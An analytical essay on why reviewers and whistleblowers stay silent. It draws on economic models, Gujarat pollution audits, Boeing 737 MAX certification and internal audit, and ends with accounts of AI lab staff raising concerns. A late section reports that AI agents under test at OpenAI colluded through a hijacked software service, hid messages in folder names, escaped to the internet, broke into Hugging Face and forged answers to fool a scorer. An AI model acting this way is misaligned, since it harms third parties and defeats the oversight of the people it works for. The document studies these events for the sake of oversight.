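Amnesty may also fail if it is the only reform. In Ercole's model, a warning succeeds only if the whistleblower speaks, enough colleagues back her, and nobody manages to discredit her. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't help if another still fails. He uses this to explain how thirty years of reforms, mainly to protect whistleblowers, could produce more reports without more of them succeeding.

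### Colleagues who build a case against the reporter

Some colleagues do more than stay silent. They file complaints about the whistleblower, write up her mistakes or give evidence that she is difficult to work with. Management can then reject her report because of doubts about her, without addressing its content. No senior manager needs to have asked for this. If the first complaint gets a sympathetic hearing, other colleagues may conclude that it is safe to add their own.

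Ercole thinks a campaign like this is easier to deter than silence because it leaves documents with names on them. Suppose that joining a successful campaign is worth 2 more to a colleague than staying silent, that the extra punishment he can expect if the truth comes out later is 1, and that he loses 3 if management accepts the report and the campaign fails. He joins only if he is at least 75% sure that the campaign will succeed, since 3/(2 − 1 + 3) = 0.75. If the extra punishment rises to 2, joining is never better than silence, however confident he is. Ercole finds no equally simple way to deter people from staying silent, because silence leaves no record of who took part.

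Deterrence is harder if the colleagues plan the campaign together. A large enough group can be sure of persuading management, so its members only have to worry about someone discovering the plot later. Ercole expects such groups to be small, because each extra member is another person who might talk. He cites a 2025 employment tribunal finding that the chairman and three directors of an English hospital trust had conspired to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns about the board. The tribunal also found that they had deleted messages to avoid being held accountable. Ercole admits that his model doesn't quite fit this case, because the plotters were themselves in charge.

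He recommends investigating a suspected plot at once, without waiting to find out whether the original report was true. People are more likely to risk plotting against an accurate report than a foolish one, so proof of a plot is some evidence that the whistleblower was right. Offering amnesty to a plotter who confesses would also make the plotters trust each other less.

The equivalent at a lab might be a series of complaints that the tester is careless, starting the week after she reported the break-in. The lab could learn something just by comparing the dates. She might still be careless, and the quickest way to find out is to have somebody else repeat the test.

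### What a new manager finds in the file

A report can also fail because of how the organisation recorded earlier ones. When a manager leaves, the successor inherits a file in which old reports may be marked "unsubstantiated", which could mean either that somebody investigated and found nothing or that nobody investigated. A successor who can't tell which will reasonably take each such entry as a sign that staff tend to make unfounded reports.

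For example, suppose that 80% of reports are genuine in a workplace with a good reporting culture and 40% in one with a bad culture, and that managers believe half of all reports get a real investigation. In Ercole's model, each "unsubstantiated" entry then multiplies the odds that the culture is good by (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.75. A new manager who starts out thinking the two cultures equally likely puts the chance of a good culture at about 19% after reading five such entries. The manager's estimate of the probability that the next report is genuine falls from 60% to 48%, even if the previous manager ignored all five reports without reading them.

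The damage is greatest where investigations have a good reputation, because readers then give more weight to an entry in the file. Managers who stay aren't affected, since they remember which reports they ignored. Ercole proposes that each trust publish, under its own name, how it dealt with every report and what happened afterwards. If a trust had called a warning "unsubstantiated" and patients later came to harm, it would then look as if the trust had failed to listen.

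Labs could have the same trouble, since a new head of safety may know little about why a predecessor dismissed a warning. A lab can avoid much of this by recording what people did about each report. A successor can learn more from "Two testers tried to repeat the break-in 50 times and never succeeded" than from "not substantiated", which could mean many different things.

Ercole presents his results as "a plausibility argument rather than a measurement". He didn't estimate any of the quantities from hospital data, and says suitable data don't exist. His model also leaves out loyalty and the ways people persuade themselves that they are behaving well. It shows that self-interested colleagues could produce the pattern the inquiries keep finding, but other explanations could fit it too.

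### Why several accusers can be less convincing than one

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how management can go wrong by waiting for a second complaint before it acts, even though waiting is a reasonable precaution in case the first complainant has a grudge. In the model, a person in power can commit several offences, each with a different witness. The witnesses decide separately whether to accuse him. Some have grudges or loyalties, and any who accuse him face retaliation if he is not convicted. A judge convicts him if it is likely enough that he committed at least one of the offences.

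If there is only one possible witness, a very heavy punishment makes offences rare and makes an accusation strong evidence of guilt. With two witnesses and the same punishment, the judge ends up convicting only when both accuse the defendant. An offender can then protect himself by committing no more than one offence. Whoever witnesses it can work out that the other witness probably saw nothing and won't accuse him, so speaking up will probably bring retaliation and no conviction.

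A witness who saw nothing has the opposite incentive. She thinks it more likely that the other witness saw something, so if she has a grudge, she is more willing to act on it. Accusations therefore depend less on what people saw, so the judge learns less from them and the offender misbehaves more often. Pei and Strulovici find that, when the punishment is heavy enough, adding witnesses reduces how much the judge learns from all the reports combined.

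Their main remedy is to judge each accusation separately. If a defendant has an independent 80% chance of being guilty of each of two offences, there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). A judge who wants 90% certainty would convict him on the combined figure but acquit him if each charge were judged separately. Judging the charges separately means that a witness no longer needs anyone else to come forward, though it seems unjust to acquit someone who is almost certainly guilty of something. In a later version of the paper, Pei and Strulovici (2021) find that combining the accusations reduces the greatest number of offences a person will commit but increases the expected number.

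An earlier version, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), discusses other remedies. With a more moderate punishment, a single accusation can sometimes be enough to convict, though those who do offend may then have more victims. The authorities could also compensate a lone witness for the retaliation, but this costs money and gives the witness and the accused a reason to collude. A third option is to put fewer people under each manager, so that fewer depend on each other to speak up.

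This problem arises when a head of development pressures reviewers one at a time, but not when four reviewers have all seen the same log, because each knows that the others could confirm the break-in. If the head of development asks only one tester per launch to soften a finding, and the lab acts only when two people complain about him, that tester has good reason to think that nobody will join her. The clothing workers were often in this position. In teams where at least one worker had reported a given kind of mistreatment, Boudreau and colleagues put the chance of a second victim at only 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment, so an employer that waited for two complaints would miss most cases.

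Pei and Strulovici's offender chooses how many people to mistreat. An AI model doesn't become dangerous in only one respect in order to divide its reviewers, but it might still be very good at cyberattacks and harmless in every other way. The cyberattack tester would then be the only reviewer with anything to report, and a lab that wanted a warning from a second specialist might never get one.

### Reporting harm that hasn't happened

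A hospital whistleblower often reports something that has already hurt patients or broken a rule, while the tester is warning about harm that may never happen. There may also have been no wrongdoing, since the developers may have built exactly what the lab asked for. These differences affect how well each model applies.

The account of retaliation applies well to a lab. It requires only that the head of development would suffer from an investigation, can guess who caused it, and can hurt that person. An investigation that delays a launch hurts him whether or not he has broken a rule. In the simplest version of the model, an investigation does not harm an honest person, but at a lab it could delay an honest team's launch too. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that frequent investigations can then backfire, because people who behave well suffer too and have less reason to keep doing so. A lab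 that checks 60% of its quiet launches would need quick checks, such as repeating one test while the team continues its other work.

Ercole's cutoff is harder to apply, because B depends on the witness turning out to be right. Repeating the test can show that a colleague who confirms the break-in is right, but a colleague who says the model is too dangerous to launch may never be proved right. If this halves the credit for backing a true report, the cutoff doubles from 6 to 12.

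Silence is also safer at a lab than at a hospital. When patients die, an inquiry can look for the warnings that managers ignored. If a dangerous model happens to do no harm, there is usually no inquiry, and nobody asks colleagues why they stayed silent. They can expect less blame, so Δ is larger. If Δ rises from 3 to 4, the cutoff rises from 6 to 7.

However, colleagues who have broken no rule have less to fear from giving evidence. If φH is 0.5 instead of 2, the cutoff falls from 6 to 4.5 without an amnesty, and an amnesty would lower it only to 4. This should make it easier to find witnesses at a lab than in a hospital where everyone on the ward has been breaking rules. But a team lead who left the break-in out of the write-up would still need the amnesty.

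Ercole also assumes that colleagues have similar ideas of how serious the problem is. Hospital colleagues might all have seen the same patients, but colleagues at a lab would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose a disaster scores 1,000 on the severity scale and colleagues multiply this by its probability. A colleague who puts the probability at 1% gets 10, which is above the cutoff of 6, and backs the tester. Another who has read the same log but puts it at 0.1% gets 1 and says nothing, even though both are honest and neither is afraid.

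## How have company-paid reviewers performed in other industries?

The economic models predict that a reviewer who depends on the people under review will often keep quiet. Evidence from three industries supports this to varying degrees. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Boeing employees certified the company's aircraft on behalf of the US government. Some companies staff their internal audit units with people who expect to become managers at the company. The Gujarat evidence is the strongest because it comes from a randomised experiment.

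### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and send their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm can't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

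*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (some $480 at the time), but a proper audit would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up readings.

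The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, starting in 2009. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers chose an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment for a harsh report. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

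Towards the end, the college staff also repeated readings, without warning the auditors, at some of the factories that had carried on as before. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means 75–100% of the limit, and "dust" means particulate matter in boiler smoke.

| | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment, central pay and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
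| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the legal limit, while the college staff found 59% above it. The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported far too many dust readings just below the limit.

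In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. The same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it, and its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reform. The reform therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Most of these auditors evidently knew how to do an accurate audit and did one when it was in their financial interest.

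The reformed factories also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. If the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believe the extreme readings were genuine.

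Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed what factories did mainly where a bad report had serious consequences. If an AI lab's executives regularly launch despite dangerous findings, honest testers are unlikely to make its developers more careful.

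### Why nobody can say which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. If they had only added checks, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have won customers. If they had assigned auditors at random but paid them less than it cost to take samples, the auditors would still have had a reason to invent them.

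When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. There was no such rise at the other factories. This suggests that the bonus itself made auditors more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise when it started, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that surprise checks helped on their own. Auditors who had recently been through one at an unreformed factory became more accurate at such factories.

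A lab that copied only one part of the reform could easily lose the benefit. Suppose it paid its testers from a separate budget but let the head of development choose them. He could no longer cut a tester's pay for reporting the break-in, but he could pick somebody else to test the next model.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The reform also did nothing about factories that avoided audits. About 30% of the factories in the study filed no report in a given year, with or without the reform, and there are signs that these included some of the dirtiest.

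Gujarat was a favourable place to try these changes because the regulator wanted accurate information. 3ie, which supports research on development programmes, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator approved the changes and joined the study team. By contrast, a chief executive who would rather not hear about a danger has little reason to pay for random checks.

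The auditors' dishonesty was also fairly easy to correct, because anyone who invents a reading knows it is false. The accountants who leaned towards an imaginary client may have believed their own judgements, so the auditor experiment gives us less reason to think that checks and bonuses would reduce their bias.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Since the 1920s, Congress has allowed the US aviation regulator, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to delegate some of its work. Boeing has had its current form of delegated authority since 2009, which lets some of its employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect production for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but while they do this work they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

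The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed official account of what went wrong with the plane. The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They blame Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for weak oversight, which they attribute to "regulatory capture".

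The committee found several cases in which Boeing's certifying employees failed to tell the FAA things that could have made the aircraft safer, according to AirInsight, an aviation news site. Business Jet Traveler adds that concerns raised inside Boeing in 2016 never reached the FAA and didn't lead to adequate design changes. The reviewer had reported the problem only to Boeing, which wanted the aircraft certified.

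Going to the FAA might not have been enough either. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Letting a tester report to someone outside her company helps only if that person is willing to act against the company's wishes.

One of Boeing's test results closely resembles the overnight break-in. The House committee describes a 10-second MCAS scenario with a Boeing test pilot as "catastrophic", while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the result with the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. The committee called this inexcusable and argued for a duty to disclose such results. Without that duty, a company can follow the rules and still withhold its most alarming result.

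The inquiry has limits as evidence. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and they knew that two aircraft had crashed, which can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The inquiry also can't show how often Boeing's certifiers stopped something dangerous, because Congress doesn't investigate crashes that were prevented. The case shows that a legal duty to be independent can fail badly, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

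### What changed after the crashes

Boeing opened an internal reporting portal in 2019 and later told its certifying employees that they could use it to report undue pressure. In 2021, it separated the administration of the certifying unit from the design engineers and the business units. In 2022, it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral third party with whom the certifiers could raise concerns about their work.

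Congress also ordered an independent review by a panel of experts, which completed its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. It found that the 2021 restructuring had reduced opportunities to interfere with the certifying unit's more than 1,000 members or retaliate against them. But opportunities remained, particularly through decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed (sent home without pay) first.

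The panel also found that managers might have to both investigate safety concerns and decide employees' pay, promotion and discipline. It thought this conflict could make employees hesitate to report problems, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

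A separate reporting line didn't fully protect the certifiers, because they could still suffer for an unwelcome finding when the company reviewed salaries or cut staff. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it moved a tester to a safety department but still asked the head of development to rate her for her bonus.

The certifiers needed experience as well as independence. The panel found that their unit had enough people but was losing experience because senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic. A newcomer who was completely free to object might still not recognise a danger in new flight software.

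Boeing executives' pay gave them only a small direct reason to care about safety. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the company's annual incentive award for 2022. That figure leaves out the effect of a crash on the share price, which gives executives a much larger financial reason to avoid one.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the panel's report, a speaker said that interference was still happening and that the FAA had cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days. In a September 2024 update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one.

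These reviews provide good evidence about reporting lines and fear of retaliation. They don't measure how many dangerous findings certifiers hold back, so we can't tell how much the restructuring improved their reports. The interviews may also make Boeing look better or worse than it was, because some employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand and others may have had grievances.

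### Internal auditors who expect to become managers

Internal auditors check their own company's controls and accounts. Some make a career of it, while others spend a short time in the audit unit to prepare for a management job elsewhere in the company (Chacko, 2020, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*). These trainees may therefore audit managers they will soon work for.

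*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* describes the concern that internal auditors will be reluctant to report accounting problems because they want to please senior managers. It draws on earlier research, including *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011), which studied how training posts affect outside auditors' fees and their view of the internal audit unit.

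Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 79 experienced internal auditors, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*. They varied whether the audit unit was a training ground for managers and whether the auditor reported to management or to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. Auditors in training-ground units made investment recommendations closer to what management wanted.

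To the researchers' surprise, auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, although a committee of the board should be the safer audience for bad news. Perhaps people are more careful about exposing their managers' mistakes to the board. A tester might tell her team lead that a launch plan is reckless but put it more gently to the directors. This was one small experiment about investments, so it is only a reason not to assume that reporting directly to the board makes reviewers candid.

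*The Impact of using Internal Audit as Management Training Ground*, a conference paper based on survey answers from internal auditors around the world in 2015, also finds that auditors were less objective and less competent where companies used internal audit to train future managers. Yet significantly more of these auditors complied with the profession's standards, which the researchers had not predicted. A company may be able to follow the standards for internal audit without having auditors who are willing to challenge its managers. Similarly, an AI lab could complete every step in its safety framework without having reviewers who are willing to challenge its managers.

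Investors care about objectivity mainly because it affects the accounts. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* examines how features of the audit unit, including its use as a training ground, relate to abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. If they are unusually large for the company's type of business, managers may be adjusting the profits. The study stresses that independence and competence are important together. Auditors need the skill to spot a clever manipulation and the independence to report it even when doing so could hurt their career prospects.

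*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) finds that managers are less likely to commit misconduct at companies with better internal audit units, even after accounting for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditors. Good auditors may deter misconduct, but honest managers may also be more willing to pay for them.

Together, the studies make it likely that a training post weakens an auditor's objectivity, and plausible that the accounts suffer as a result, but they don't show how much worse the accounts get. They are relevant to an AI lab if its testers usually hope to move to the development team. The head of development then doesn't need to offer the tester anything for describing the break-in mildly, because the tester already knows that the head of development does the hiring.

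### How similar is AI safety review?

The table compares the three cases with review at an AI lab. The entries on careers are partly informed guesses, as are the entries for internal auditors and labs on how soon mistakes become apparent.

| | Gujarat's auditors | Boeing's certifiers | Internal auditors in training posts | Reviewers at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable standard? | Yes, a number for most pollutants | Partly, with assumptions about how pilots react | Partly, since some accounting rules need judgement | For some tests, but often not for the final threshold |
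| How likely is a later check? | 20% of readings under the reform | The FAA oversees the work, and a crash brings an inquiry | Outside auditors examine the accounts | It depends largely on what the lab allows |
| Where else can the reviewer work? | For other factories, which may also want leniency | For other aircraft companies | Elsewhere, but the promised promotion is inside | At other labs, perhaps at the cost of unearned shares |
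| How soon does a mistake show? | In about ten days, if someone checks | Nearly 20 months from certification to the first crash | Perhaps years | Days for some flaws, perhaps never for a rare danger |

The numerical limits in Gujarat made cheating much easier to expose. When 73% of dust readings fall just below a limit, an outsider has good reason to suspect cheating and can find out by repeating some of the readings. Nobody could look for the same pattern at a lab that releases a few models a year and has to judge whether one server counts as "many" critical systems. Even precise rules may not be enough, since the 737 MAX was unsafe although both Boeing and the FAA suggested that it had complied with the regulations.

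The lab can have the break-in checked later if it keeps the AI model, the server software and the tester's instructions, but one repeat may not prove much. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor could blame a single discrepancy on a change at the factory. The researchers in Gujarat could detect false reporting because they compared hundreds of readings. Similarly, if a second tester tries the break-in once and fails, the lab can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the second tester was unlucky. It would need many attempts to find out. The lab would also need to protect random outside checks from cancellation for them to work as the theoretical models predict.

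AI testers may find new work more easily than the other reviewers, because few people have their skills. A tester who can move to another lab has less to fear from an angry head of development than a Boeing engineer worried about a furlough. But she would still lose any shares she hadn't yet earned, and her next employer will probably also build AI models and may prefer someone with a reputation for being easy to work with. The Gujarat auditors also had many possible customers, which encouraged leniency because the customers wanted it.

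The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI safety reviews is how soon anyone learns that a reviewer was wrong. In Gujarat, a second reading could expose a false report within weeks, so the researchers could pay auditors for accuracy. A lab could do something similar for test scores by paying a tester less when a colleague gets much higher scores from the same model in the same time. But it can't pay for accuracy this way when a reviewer estimates a small chance of disaster, because a launch without incident doesn't show whether the estimate was right.

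## What happened when staff at AI labs raised concerns?

Nobody has yet published an investigation of an AI lab on the scale of the Congressional inquiry into Boeing. Most of what outsiders know comes from resignation letters, anonymous employees who spoke to journalists, and labs' reports about themselves. These sources often show that somebody was worried, but it is much harder to tell from them whether anyone hid a finding or pressured a colleague, or whether people looked at the same facts and disagreed.

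### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause on shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take them back. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back. It dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises.

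This is the clearest case of pressure on record because OpenAI wrote it into a contract. But the contract barred criticism of any kind, so nobody can tell whether it stopped staff from disclosing any particular danger.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop enforcing such promises, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Lawmakers have since protected some kinds of reports, and the mood among staff has changed too. In September 2026, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said under her own name that AI companies needed to slow down,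 The Irish Times reported.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 and explained why in a New York Times guest essay about advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. She feared that an advertising business built on what people had told the chatbot about their health and relationships would give OpenAI reasons to influence its users in ways that nobody yet understands. OpenAI had said earlier that it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue. It didn't respond to Scripps News.

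Hitzig disagreed with her employer about how it should make money. She warned about incentives, so readers could judge her argument without seeing a secret test result. Under the old exit agreement, publishing the essay could have cost her any shares she had earned.

In the same week, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led research on safeguards. He wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that it had been hard to make sure the organisation's principles really guided its actions. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) adds that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

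His job was much closer to safety review than Hitzig's, so a specific complaint from him would have carried a lot of weight. But his letter doesn't mention a particular model or decision, so outsiders have nothing to check. He may have been under pressure to compromise, or he may have felt the frustration common in fast-growing companies. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but that doesn't show that he knew of the change or objected to it.

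### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model with tools that can carry out long tasks by itself. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the attack.

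Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with another research organisation, Redwood Research, reports that the agents responded by finding one another through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, and turning it into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to forge the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

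OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board on Artifactory, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI doesn't name the team or mention whom it told. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

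Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, the agents were back on the internet and had a new board, with messages hidden in folder names.

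At least two groups of employees had seen the agents' messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage apparently didn't know about them. The leaders fixed what looked like a hole in a piece of software. If they had known the agents were cooperating, they might have asked why and kept the tests off for longer.

According to OpenAI, one reason for the gap may be that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the breach as a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security. Dividing safety work among specialists can create this kind of gap. In this case, the people who handle break-ins may not have thought the messages were important, and the people who would have thought so may not have been on call.

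OpenAI was also slow to discover what its agents had done. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

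### Was it collusion?

Nothing in the reports shows that anyone at OpenAI hid the message board or pressed a colleague to ignore it. The decision of 27 June turned out badly, but honest people also overrule warnings, so it doesn't prove collusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest responders would let such a test continue 30% of the time, and responders who wanted to protect the test would do so 90% of the time. Someone who had put the chance of collusion at 5% should raise it to about 14% on learning that the test continued. That is a reason to ask more questions, but honest misjudgement is still far more likely.

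OpenAI's actions in early July also suggest an honest mistake. Responders shut Artifactory down the same day they found clear evidence of a break-in, and OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. People trying to keep the matter quiet probably would not have done that. However, the tests restarted very soon afterwards, which might mean that someone was in a hurry for the results. In its account of those days, OpenAI does not explain why the tests restarted so quickly.

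OpenAI almost certainly did miss warning signs, since it had little to gain from inventing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's report is less reliable on why people acted as they did. The company wrote it with help from outside lawyers and security experts, in the same week Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, so it had good reason to choose its words carefully.

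METR and Redwood can't fill this gap. Their three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI, investigated what the agents did. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents during training, including the one in May. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

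METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relations with labs and worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators again. It says that this influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR and Redwood have provided good independent evidence about the agents, but there is hardly any about the staff who decided to let them continue.

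OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. It is also building software to end a test automatically if staff don't answer an alarm quickly. The software wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because staff answered the alarm and decided the test could continue. The escalation rules might have helped, since they cover attempts by agents to coordinate without permission.

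### Jacob Coxon and the staff groups

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private to being afraid. Axios printed the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

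Coxon's account of what people say in private is second-hand but has some support. The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying". Another said that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. KEYT describes Coxon as relatively junior, so he may have known little about how executives reach decisions, but he was well placed to hear what his colleagues feared.

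If he is right, some senior people described the danger more mildly to the public than to each other. This resembles a tester moving a break-in to an appendix, but his claim was about AI in general, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of omitting a particular test result from a Risk Report. Some leaders had also been fairly open. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

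That letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Coxon thought labs were already gambling with people's lives, so he and Amodei could agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. The record shows disagreement and some reluctance to sound alarmist in public.

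Coxon's resignation encouraged others to speak. The Irish Times describes researchers at several labs organising in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, and six people said some staff were urging executives to pause development. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, asked those who stayed in their jobs to think about how they could use their influence.

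When staff raise a concern as a group, it is harder for a manager to single out one complainer, and the group can reach people who each stayed quiet because the others did. But the members chose each other because they agree, so a warning with fifty signatures doesn't represent fifty independent judgements.

The executives' response was sympathetic but conditional. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay that called for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed with it. Two people told the newspaper that labs feared they could break competition law if they agreed to pause together. Hubinger seems to have kept his job, since The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* still listed him as head of alignment science in late November.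 A junior tester can't infer from one senior researcher's experience how she would be treated, but it is a better sign than a dismissal would have been.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Staff concerns and test results have also led labs to stop or delay work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version of the model it had found still running. In August, it was still delaying the release of its next model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated incidents in which its models had acted without permission.

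These pauses came after harm or a near miss, so they show that a lab can react to a danger it has already seen. Infobae reports that in its next pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In late May, a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but OpenAI had carried on testing and training. Its decision to stop after a similar sign in September suggests that it had learned something, though public attention may have had as much to do with the decision as better judgement.

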